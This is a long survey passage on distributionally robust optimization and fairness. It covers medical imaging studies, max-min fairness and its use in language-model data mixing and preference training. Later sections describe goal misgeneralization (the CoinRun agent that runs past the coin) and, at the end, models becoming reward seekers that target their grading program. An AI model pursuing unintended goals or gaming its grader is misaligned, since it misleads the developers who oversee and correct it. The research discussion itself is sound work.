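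For yes-or-no predictions and the 0-or-1 loss, the converse also holds. The loss among the ill is then the rate of missed cases, and the loss among the healthy is the rate of false alarms, so risk invariance requires both rates to be equal for men and women, which is equalized odds. For models that output probabilities, risk invariance is weaker than separation, because two groups can have the same average loss but different predictions. However, Makar and D'Amour prove that the most accurate risk-invariant model satisfies separation. This result needs a further assumption about the graph, that pneumonia affects the X-ray only through signs the model can recover from the image, whatever the patient's sex. Makar and D'Amour give electrocardiograms as a case where a similar assumption fails, because heart disease looks very different in children and adults.

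In this setting, separation lowers accuracy on the training population, where a patient's sex helps to predict pneumonia, but it does not lower the best performance that a model can keep constant across the shifts. Demographic parity conflicts with achieving that performance because, if more women than men have pneumonia, the best risk-invariant model will on average give women higher probabilities of it.

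Makar and D'Amour tested this on 21,232 X-ray studies. In training, 90% of patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of healthy patients were men, and in the test sets these figures ranged from 10% to 95%. An ordinary network did best on the training mix but got worse quickly as the mix changed. A method designed for robustness came closer to equal error rates than a method that penalized violations of separation directly. The direct method has to compare men and women within each label, and an average batch of 64 images contained about two men with pneumonia. A method that penalized violations of demographic parity came closer to parity than the robust method did, but was less robust.

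### When similar people should get similar predictions

Covariate shift is the reverse case. *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2022) links it to fairness too, but to individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions.

For example, a model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies may change its answer from attorney to paralegal when someone replaces the name and pronouns. If the training data contain few female attorneys, the model will do badly in a population with more of them. Requiring the same answer for both versions lets the model apply to women what it learned from men's biographies. The researchers do this with a penalty on a model $f$,

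$$\mathcal{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big)^2,$$

where $K_{ij}$ is large if persons $i$ and $j$ are similar in the respects that matter. The $n$ people include unlabeled members of the target population. Their theorem bounds the error there:

$$\text{target error}\ \le\ \alpha\,\big[\text{source error}+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\hat f)\big]+\beta\,\mathcal{R}(f_0).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the trained model, $f_0$ is the true average outcome for each input, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty in training, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the loss, the penalty and the amounts of data. The last term is small only if $f_0$ is itself fair by the chosen measure of similarity. If people who are similar by that measure have different outcomes, the bound gets weaker. The target population must also have some similarity to the source, or the source labels cannot be carried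 over to it.

Mukherjee and colleagues also show that methods for handling distribution shift can make a model individually fair. If two populations differ only in their proportions of male and female attorneys, a method that makes their features indistinguishable has to discard names and pronouns, which makes the model individually fair. Experiments on biographies and toxic comments supported the effect in both directions. This result doesn't conflict with the second hospital's loss of equal error rates, because individual fairness doesn't constrain group error rates.

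### When balancing the data fails

Balancing was one of the most successful remedies on the spurious-correlation benchmarks. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, ask when it produces a model that is both risk invariant and as accurate as possible. They balance the data so that the label $Y$ and an attribute $Z$ are independent, then test the model where the spurious correlation is absent. They consider four causal graphs:

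- The label causes the relevant part of the input, and the attribute causes a separate part. A hidden common cause makes label and attribute correlated. In the experiment, the label is whether a digit is low or high, and the attribute is the color of some added noise.
- The input causes the label, as when the text of a review determines whether readers find it helpful. A hidden factor affects both the label and the attribute.
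- The first graph applies, but a second attribute is also correlated with the label, and nobody balances for it.
- The label and the attribute jointly determine some part of the input.

| Causal structure | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | 88% | 84% | 0.02 |
| Input causes label | 58% | 40% | 0.06 |
| Second attribute | 65% | 56% | 0.09 |
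| Joint effect on the input | 67% | 0% | 0.55 |

The second row comes from Amazon reviews and the others from handwritten digits, so the accuracies are not all comparable. Worst-group accuracy on the first task was 38% without balancing.

Balancing works if the relevant features are independent of the attribute given the label, and the rest of the input is independent of both the label and the relevant features given the attribute. Only the first graph meets both conditions.

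Reviews don't meet the first condition. If either good writing or the hidden factor can make a review helpful, helpful reviews without the hidden factor will tend to be better written. Writing quality and the attribute are therefore related among reviews with the same label, and they remain related after balancing. Balancing made error rates more equal, but accuracy on the training mix was 57%, compared with 66% for a model trained on data balanced only by label.

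The joint effect breaks the second condition. In that experiment, one color appeared only when the label and the attribute were both 0, so even after balancing, every digit of that color had label 0. A model that learns to predict label 0 from that color will misclassify every test digit that has the color but has label 1, which would explain the worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Adding a fairness penalty helps in some of these cases and hurts in others. For reviews, a penalty that made predictions independent of the attribute worked on the original data but discarded useful information after balancing. On CelebA, a penalty for unequal error rates reduced the gap between men and women to 0.001, but the model's worst-group accuracy was 15%. Balancing left a gap of 0.125 but had a worst-group accuracy of 67%. The penalized model is nearly perfect by a parity criterion but far worse than the balanced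 model by the max-min criterion.

### How much of the formal claim survives

Fairness and robustness are therefore formally the same problem only for some pairs of fairness criteria and distribution shifts. For max-min fairness, the equivalence requires no causal graph, only that the distribution within each group stays the same. For equalized odds, it holds when the label causes the input and the shift changes only the mix of groups among the positives and among the negatives. Those conditions are plausible for some medical images, but much less so for loan repayment or reoffending, where a person's circumstances help cause the outcome and differ between places.

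Barrainkua and colleagues note that most real shifts combine several kinds. A new hospital may have more women among its pneumonia patients, which keeps equal error rates equal, and also sicker patients in one group, which can make them unequal. Singh and colleagues prove that no method can keep a model fair and accurate under arbitrary shifts. In his 2022 talk *Can Fairness be Retained Over Distribution Shifts?*, the learning theorist Shai Ben-David also reported more about what fair data representations cannot achieve than about what they can. A team that wants both fairness and robustness from one method has to say which changes it expects and defend a causal account of them. It usually can't confirm that account until it has labeled data from the new population.

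## 2020 to 2026: whether worst-group training makes models fairer

Max-min fairness borrows from John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that inequalities in income, wealth and authority are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. Rawls imagined people choosing their society's rules without knowing their place in it, and thought they would first consider how badly off the worst-placed person could be. Worst-group training treats accuracy as the good to distribute. By the same reasoning, patients who didn't know which group they would belong to would want the model that is most accurate for its worst group.

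### The case against equalizing errors

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) and *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) developed this ideal as an alternative to parity criteria. Diana and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which children are at risk of abuse, where most of the families involved may be disadvantaged. If the only way to equalize error rates is to make more mistakes about one group and no fewer about any other, equalizing them makes things worse for people who are already badly off.

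A short proof supports their preference. Let $g_i$ be the error rate on group $i$ of a model with the lowest possible worst-group error, and let $g'$ be the common error rate of any model that errs equally on all groups. Then

$$g_i\ \le\ \max_j g_j\ \le\ g' .$$

The second step holds because $g'$ is the equal-error model's highest group error, and no model has a lower highest group error than the minimax model. So no group is better off under equal errors. Diana and colleagues add that one way to build the best equal-error model is to start with the minimax model and deliberately add mistakes for every group that isn't already the worst off.

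The max-min criterion allows harm to a better-off group, although the harm itself never improves a model's score. A model with group error rates of 9% and 12% ties with one that has 12% for both groups. Martinez and colleagues break such ties by requiring Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other model is better for one group and at least as good for the rest. Diana and colleagues choose the minimax model with the lowest overall error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) applies a stricter rule, minimizing the highest group error, then the second highest, and so on.

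Diana and colleagues' algorithm is a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner trains the best model for the current group weights, and the regulator raises each group's weight exponentially with its error. Group DRO adjusts its weights in much the same way, but during a single training run. With $K$ groups, the game needs $\ln K/(2\epsilon^2)$ rounds to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-group error. For four groups and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, that is about 280 complete training runs. The proof assumes that the learner always finds the model with the lowest weighted error, which is realistic for linear regression but not for classifiers judged by their error rate.

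They also offer a relaxed version, which minimizes overall error while keeping every group's error at or below a chosen level. This departs somewhat from the Rawlsian ideal, but it suits cases where a tiny improvement for the group with the highest error would greatly increase error for the others.

### Who counts as worst off

Rawls's principle concerns people's prospects under a society's main institutions, but the group with the lowest accuracy under one model may be doing well in every other respect. In the Adult income data, Martinez and colleagues' ordinary logistic regression correctly classified 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men, probably because fewer women in the data had high incomes, so "low income" was usually the right answer for them. Minimax training on these data therefore focuses on improving predictions for men.

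The criterion also allows any gap that doesn't raise the worst error rate. In *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark for medical imaging, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) suggest that this is acceptable for diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient doesn't disadvantage another. It is harder to accept when patients compete for intensive-care beds, since better predictions for one group can push another down the list. Zong and colleagues would prioritize parity in such cases.

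Accuracy also doesn't measure how decisions affect people. A missed cancer and a false alarm each count as one mistake. A developer could apply the max-min rule to missed cases alone, but then a model that flags everyone would get a perfect score. In the 2018 autocomplete study, users at least reported whether the predictions helped them, while the medical studies below evaluate only the predictions.

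### Leveling down

Philosophers use "leveling down" for equality achieved by making the better-off worse off. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained CelebA classifiers with a penalty on the difference in true positive rates between men and women. As they strengthened the penalty, the difference shrank, but accuracy fell for both groups. This is more extreme than leveling down, because even the group the model already served worse lost accuracy.

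The penalty has little to correct during training because a large network makes almost no mistakes on its training data, which is also why Group DRO at first failed on CelebA. Yet the penalties did shrink the gap on new data. Anything that makes a network worse for everyone can make it look fairer, since even a network that guesses at random has equal true positive rates across groups. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some penalties act mainly by adding noise to training.

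Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging fairness methods by the accuracy of the worst-off group, which random guessing can't improve. This supports the max-min criterion as a measure but not worst-group training, which can fail if it uses only training errors. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, notes that when models are already minimax optimal, minimax methods find solutions indistinguishable from ERM's. Of the methods Zietlow and colleagues tested, only their own helped the disadvantaged groups. It generates varied synthetic images for whichever group does worst on held-out data.

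*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces leveling down to how the field measures fairness. Researchers who look only at how performance is distributed between groups can correct only that distribution. The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default" and proposes starting from the harms people suffer instead. It accepts that leveling down could sometimes be justified, but finds that the field does not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it. Max-min fairness avoids the leveling-down objection, but the wider criticism still applies because worst-group accuracy also describes how performance is distributed.

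### Groups that stay worst off

A theorem of Martinez and colleagues helps to explain why some groups remain worst off under any weights. For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the loss of group $g$ is

$$R_g=\mathbb{E}_g\big[p_g(X)\,(1-p_g(X))\big]+\mathbb{E}_g\big[(p_g(X)-h(X))^2\big],$$

where $p_g(X)$ is the true probability of the outcome for members of the group with features $X$, and $h$ is the model. The group weights affect $h$ and therefore the second term. The first term is a floor set by the data. If the outcome doesn't depend on the group once the features are known, the second term is zero for every group and the weights make no difference at all.

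In a made-up example, a scan gives each patient a low, middle or high score. The scan was developed for group A and works poorly for group B.

| Score | Share of each group | Ill in A | Ill in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| Middle | 20% | 90% | 49% |
| High | 40% | 95% | 70% |

If the model sees only the score, it should flag high scores and clear low ones, so the only choice is whether to flag those in the middle.

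| Rule | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag middle and high scores | 6.0% | 34.2% |
| Flag high scores only | 22.0% | 33.8% |

Worst-group training picks the second rule, so group B gains 0.4 points and group A loses 16. If exactly half of B's middle scores came from ill patients, any weighting that led to the second rule would hurt A without helping B.

One repair is to compare each group with its own possibilities. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) maximizes the smallest value, over groups, of

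$$\rho_g=\frac{r_g^0-R_g}{r_g^0-r_g^*},$$

where $r_g^0$ is the group's loss at a baseline and $r_g^*$ is its best achievable loss. With coin-tossing as the baseline, the first rule gives A 100% of its possible improvement and B 98%. The second gives B 100% but A only 64%, so the first rule wins. Słowik and Bottou's proposal to subtract each group's best achievable loss leads to the same choice. Both repairs take the floor as given, though, and B's floor is high only because someone built the scan for A. A Rawlsian has good reason to object to that.

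What would help B depends on why its floor is high:

- **Noisy labels.** Zong and colleagues cite evidence that labels in one large X-ray collection are much noisier for some groups than for others. If 30% of a group's recorded diagnoses were wrong, even a perfect model would appear to err on 30% of it. Extra weight would teach the model more of those mistakes, whereas having doctors recheck the labels would remove them.
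- **Missing features.** A scan that worked as well for B as for A would bring B's error rate down to about 6% under the first rule, at no cost to A.
- **A harder task.** Some diseases are simply less visible in some patients. More examples help a model get closer to the floor but do not lower it, so the best remedy may be to send uncertain cases to a doctor.

### Patient records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested worst-group training on health records. They predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, and readmission within 30 days using records from 212,140 patients at Stanford's hospitals. They also predicted death in hospital using two intensive-care databases, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. They defined groups by race and ethnicity, sex, or age, and compared ordinary ERM on all patients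 with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, model selection by worst-group performance, and five versions of DRO.

Training with ERM on all patients usually worked at least as well as every alternative, whether measured overall, for the worst group or for each group separately. For deaths at Stanford, DRO's only improvement was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90, meaning that predicted risks were closer to actual death rates. For readmission, no method improved on ERM. Balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients in the Stanford death model, but exceptions like this followed no clear pattern.

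Their results also show that the worst-off group depends on the metric. By AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, the Stanford model did worst among racial groups for White patients (0.80), and it did worse for men (0.78) than for women (0.85). But its calibration was worst for Black patients. Average loss mostly followed the death rate, which was 0.7% among patients under 30 and 4.1% among those aged 75 to 90. A model that predicted only each group's death rate would have a loss of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one, so a worst-loss objective would concentrate on the older patients before the model had learned anything about individual patients.

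One of the five versions of DRO subtracts this baseline. When patients were grouped by age, DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients, and the version that subtracts the baseline worsened them least. That fits the explanation, but the version that compared groups by AUC worsened them most, so the death rate can't fully explain the results.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a particular group will often require data from more of its patients or new features that make the outcome easier to predict. They acknowledge that large datasets and high-capacity models may have masked benefits that would appear with less data, and that estimates for small groups were imprecise. They gave DRO the network size, learning rate and dropout rate that had worked best for ERM. This may have put DRO at a disadvantage, because Group DRO's success on Waterbirds and CelebA depended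 on regularization that was bad for ERM.

### Medical images

*MEDFAIR* compares ERM with ten remedies, including Group DRO, on ten medical imaging datasets, ranging from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. The groups are defined by age, sex, race or skin type. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models and found that no remedy was consistently better than ERM across datasets to a statistically significant degree, whether they measured worst-group AUC, the gap between groups or overall AUC. A test that compares so many methods can miss modest gains, but it should have detected gains as large as those on CelebA.

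The worst group did do significantly better when they selected among ERM models by the worst group's AUC instead of overall AUC, and overall AUC was not significantly lower. Idrissi and colleagues had found the same on the spurious-correlation benchmarks. The benefit is less clear on patient records, where Pfohl and colleagues found that selecting by worst-group AUC slightly raised the overall AUC of the Stanford model for predicting death but not its worst-group AUC.

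SWAD ranked highest among the remedies on both worst-group and overall AUC, though its lead over ERM wasn't significant either. It averages a network's parameters over many points in training and uses no group labels. Zong and colleagues suggest that it does well because real data mix several sources of bias, such as label noise, scarce groups and misleading features, while most remedies target only one. They also found that methods of this kind sometimes raised every group's performance but widened the gap between groups, which is an improvement by the max-min criterion and a failure by parity.

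These studies used networks that are small by current standards. *FairMedFM* (2024) provides a benchmark of 17 datasets and 20 foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The paper describes research on the fairness of these models in medical imaging as still at an early stage.

### Fairness at a second site

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, used 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states to train a model to recognize skin conditions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

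To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph and tested each part of it for change. For example, they reweighted the cases so that age and sex matched in the two countries, then checked whether the conditions still differed. Almost everything had changed. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more common and others rarer, and the images differed even for patients of similar age and sex with the same condition. They call this a compound shift. It violates the causal conditions under which fairness carries over, and the worst-group guarantee no longer holds either, because it requires that patients within each group stay the same.

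The problem can arise within one hospital. The researchers trained a second model on 17,641 patients from general intensive-care units to predict stays longer than three days, and tested it on 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but patients aged 45 to 64 were underserved in the general units and overserved in the cardiac units. The researchers then adjusted the predictions to equalize error rates across ages in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units, where the model became less fair than it had been without the correction.

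Neither experiment used Group DRO, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) included it among six training methods in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks and groups defined by age, race, sex, or race and sex together. They measured fairness mainly by the difference between groups in the share of ill patients the model missed.

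When tested on data from the same source as their training data, ERM models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and DANN, which removes group information from a network's features, could close this gap while keeping AUC similar. The results also held when performance was measured by the worst group's AUC, so parity does not always require leveling down. However, for the task of identifying healthy X-rays, fairer models had larger differences in calibration between groups and lower average precision.

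These results need not conflict with *MEDFAIR*, because the two studies measured different things. A group's AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients within that group. Two groups can have the same AUC and very different rates of missed illness if one group's scores are lower throughout. A remedy can therefore remove much of the gap in missed cases without making the model better at telling ill patients from healthy ones.

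Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relation was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs with patients grouped by race and sex.

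A gap between groups depends on how much each group's performance changes. One model trained on California X-rays to identify healthy patients had almost equal error rates for men and women. In Boston, the share of ill patients it called healthy rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 among men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Across 42 combinations of site, task and attribute, choosing models whose features encoded the least demographic information was a better way to get a small gap outside Boston than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN did best, which favors a method from domain adaptation over worst-group training. However, Yang and colleagues warn against discarding demographic information when it has a causal role, as sex does in breast cancer.

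### Where the large gains came from

Worst-group training can make a model fairer, but much less reliably than the early benchmark results suggested. Part of the reason may be how researchers define the groups. The groups in Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI combine an attribute with a label, whereas the studies of patient records grouped people only by sex, age or race.

Martinez and colleagues' own experiments show the same contrast. In one, which predicted deaths in intensive care, the eight groups were defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Minimax training raised worst-group accuracy from 19.0% to 72.6% but lowered average accuracy from 89.5% to 76.2%. Sampling the groups equally instead raised worst-group accuracy to 66.8%. Much of the gain probably came from predicting death more often, since the ordinary model did badly on patients who died. On the Adult dataset, where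 the groups were men and women, worst-group accuracy rose by at most one percentage point.

There is good evidence that worst-group training makes models fairer in practice when they neglect a rare combination of label and attribute, but little that it does so for demographic groups in ordinary medical data, where ERM usually did as well. The evidence that it improves both fairness and robustness is weaker still, because the largest of these tests found that fairness in one place often failed to predict fairness in another. A hospital that adopts such a model has to measure the model's errors for each group of its own patients, and keep doing so as those patients change.

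## 2020 to 2026: language models and advanced AI

Whether DRO helps with the failures people fear from advanced AI depends on which failures those are. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten research fields by how helpful further work in each would be for preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. The scores for robustness to distribution shift and for fairness are far apart, though Critch calls all the scores entirely subjective.

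| Field | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect expected by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distribution shift | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Training several agents together | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| Theory of agents and decisions | 3/10 | 7/10 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 3/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 4/10 |
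| Interpretability | 8/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 5/10 |

### Why robustness scored low and fairness high

Critch gives two reasons for the low score. Technology companies can't sell unreliable products, so they will pay for robustness research anyway, and progress will mostly let them release AI systems sooner. Researchers in the field also rarely think about the structure of society, so they don't see the effects of what they help build.

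The case for fairness research rests mostly on its social effects, not on any algorithm. It makes computer scientists think about values that serve a whole society and about the people around their inventions. It may also work against the concentration of power, since it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. It shows that companies can meet a public demand on AI, which makes such demands harder to dismiss. Critch notes that few fairness researchers have had existential safety in mind.

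Group DRO belongs to both fields, so its score in the ranking is 1 or 6 depending on which label its users choose. Critch's reasoning seems to support the lower score, because a method that raises accuracy on blond men does little to spread power or teach anyone about society.

In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the argument about early release. The argument seems to depend on companies releasing a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, in which case better methods would bring the release forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, if a company releases a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 15, a product with 8 for reliability has to reach 7 for speed. If research raises its reliability to 9,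 the company can release it at a speed of 6, so the product comes out earlier and is more reliable.

Critch replied that reliability matters so much in such decisions that one can treat it as roughly the only factor. Neither side offered data. The answer probably differs between products, since a self-driving car's mistake costs its maker far more than a chatbot's.

Critch had calculated that to be even 55% sure that a million risky operations, such as handing tasks to an AI system, will all be safe, one needs to be about 99.99994% sure of each. Developers may have watched the first thousand succeed under controlled conditions, but conditions change. In a second exchange, Christiano pointed out that keeping a tested property when conditions change is basically the goal of robustness research, and that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behavior that developers would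 have recognized as bad if they had seen it in training. If those people are right, the rating of 1 is too low. If the worst harms come from interactions between many systems that each do what their owners want, as Critch fears, robustness research addresses a smaller part of the problem.

Commenters also objected to the high score for fairness. Daniel Filan argued that meeting a public demand on industry is not valuable in itself, because many such demands are unjust or ineffective, for example when established firms shape regulations to keep out competitors. Rohin Shah, who was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope, disagreed with how governance was ranked relative to robustness.

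### Two goals that coincide in training

Work on robustness usually focuses on whether a model stays accurate. An agent, a system that chooses actions, can also fail by keeping its skills in a new setting but using them for the wrong purpose. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and the best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021).

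Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The player runs and jumps past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

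In CoinRun, the spurious correlation is in the goal instead of the label. The coin's position plays the same role as the background in Waterbirds. But unlike Waterbirds, which has a few training images that break the correlation, CoinRun had no training levels with the coin away from the end. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward on every training level, so they tie within any group of those levels and under any set of weights. Group DRO therefore can't favor either one, and the agent's goal depends on which is easier to learn.

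Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin in a small share of training levels. Moving it in even a few percent of them made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in tests. Once the training data includes such levels, reweighting could help. If 2% of levels have the coin elsewhere, and an agent that runs to the end happens to touch it in half of those, that agent gets the coin in 99% of all levels. An agent that goes for the coin gets it in 100%, so their average rewards barely differ. In the worst group, the levels where the coin was moved, the rates are 50% and 100%.

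*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes further cases in which a system learned the wrong goal even though its designers had rewarded the right thing. One agent had to visit colored spheres in a particular order and trained alongside an expert that did so correctly. The agent learned to follow the expert, and when the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner even though it lost points. The researchers also prompted a language model with examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables. When given a problem with no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question before answering.

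*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applied a worst-case objective to this problem. For a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, let $V_e(\pi)$ be its expected reward on level $e$ and $V_e^*$ the highest reward any policy could get there. The difference is the regret, and training minimizes its largest value:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_e\ \big[V_e^*-V_e(\pi)\big].$$

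Subtracting the best possible result on each level keeps training from concentrating on levels where even that result is poor. Słowik and Bottou had proposed a similar subtraction for groups of people.

Minimizing worst-case regret has an advantage over maximizing average reward when training stops slightly short of the optimum, as it always does. If the coin lies elsewhere in one level in a thousand, and an agent that runs to the end loses half the reward there, its average loss is only 0.05% of the reward. Training that stops within 0.1% of the best average could therefore produce either goal, while training that gets within 0.1% of the lowest worst-case regret can't produce an agent that loses half the reward on any level in the set. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a result of this kind. In small grid worlds, methods that search for high-regret levels were more resistant to goal misgeneralization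 than training on randomly chosen levels, though they did not always find the policy that the theory recommends.

Of the DRO research discussed so far, this work comes closest to supporting the claim about advanced AI, because it reduces a failure that safety researchers worry about in its own right. However, the designers must be able to generate levels where the apparent goal and the intended one lead to different behavior, and the reward must be correct on those levels. Both requirements are easy to meet in a grid world, but for an AI system that works in a company for months, someone would first have to think of the situations in which the two goals lead to different behavior.

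### Choosing the training data of language models

The largest early application of Group DRO to language models had a different aim, which was to train them more cheaply. A language model learns from many sources, such as web pages, books, program code and medical papers, and its developers must decide how much of each to use. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues, who included Percy Liang, chose the proportions with a small model. For $k$ sources with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, the objective is

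$$\min_\theta\ \max_\alpha\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss per token (a word or part of one) on source $i$, and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model that the developers have already trained on an initial mix. The difference shows how much the new model could still improve. If it has a loss of 3.1 on web pages, where the reference model has 3.0, and 1.9 on code, where the reference model has 1.5, ordinary Group DRO would give more weight to the web pages. DoReMi gives more to the code. Oren and colleagues had subtracted a similar baseline in 2019.

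The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the initial mix.
2. Train another small model with the objective above, and average the weights $\alpha$ over the whole run.
3. Sample the data in those proportions and train the large model on them in the ordinary way.

Xie and colleagues used small models of 280 million parameters to set the mix of training data for a model with 8 billion. The new mix raised average accuracy on a set of tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the default mix of a standard text collection, and the model reached the default's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its predictions improved on every source, even those whose share had shrunk. Xie and colleagues did not train the large model on a worst-case objective, which fits Słowik and Bottou's view that DRO is mainly a way to find weights for the training data.

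The gain also seems to fit Critch's prediction, since a method from robustness research helped developers build capable models sooner. How much DRO contributed is less clear. In *Aioli*, Mayee Chen and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of learning the mix, including DoReMi, and found that none consistently beat taking equal amounts from each source. Simple balancing had also matched Group DRO in most cases on the spurious-correlation benchmarks.

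### Training on the preferences of different users

After learning from text, a language model usually goes through preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. If most people in the data prefer short answers and a minority prefer detailed ones, a single reward model will mostly reflect the majority. The minority's preferences have little weight in the reward model's average loss, just as a small group's labels have little weight in a classifier's average loss.

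Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that no single reward model can represent sufficiently different preferences well. Their method sorts people into groups by the choices they make, so it needs no demographic data, and learns a reward $r_u$ for each group $u$. It then trains the language model $\pi$ for the group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

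Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's answer. The last term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence with weight $\beta$, keeps the model close to the version it started from. Chakraborty and colleagues measured win rates, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats another's. They report that win rates rose by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, with no loss for the majority.

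Those gains are large for a worst-case method, perhaps because the groups wanted different things from the same prompt. In the medical studies, by contrast, most groups needed the same correct diagnosis. But the objective compares satisfaction between groups, and people's choices don't show how to make that comparison. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would leave every predicted choice the same, yet that group might never again count as the worst-off. Developers have to fix a common zero point, which is both a moral and a technical decision. They also have to decide which preferences deserve protection, since the worst-served group could be people who want help with fraud.

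*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids comparing rewards by training directly on people's choices and minimizing the highest group loss. In one experiment, the groups were countries and the data came from an international opinion survey. The method improved results for the worst-served groups and reduced the imbalance between groups. But it brings back an older problem, that a group whose members disagree among themselves will have a high loss under any model.

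Other researchers use DRO to protect preference training against distribution shift. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, guard against changes in users' prompts. They trained reward models on one collection of human feedback and tested them on two others. Robust training improved average accuracy, most clearly on some tasks such as reasoning. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against changes in users' preferences, using Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler balls.

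*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti et al., 2026) applies reinforcement learning to mathematics problems, grouped by how often the current model solves them. The method gives more training to the groups that need it, and the paper reports a relative gain of about 10% in the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. As with DoReMi, the main result is a more capable model.

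So DRO has real uses in language models, and in the work on users' preferences, fairness and alignment share an objective and a training run. But these papers measure accuracy, loss and win rates, and a model could do well on all these measures and still pursue a goal that its developers did not intend.

### A strategy that works in every environment

More varied training stopped the CoinRun agent from running past the coin, but recent research on reinforcement learning gives a reason to doubt that enough variety would leave only the intended goal. A model can become a reward seeker, which cares about whatever produces its reward, such as the program that grades its answers, instead of the task itself. This strategy works in every training environment, so more variety may not remove it.

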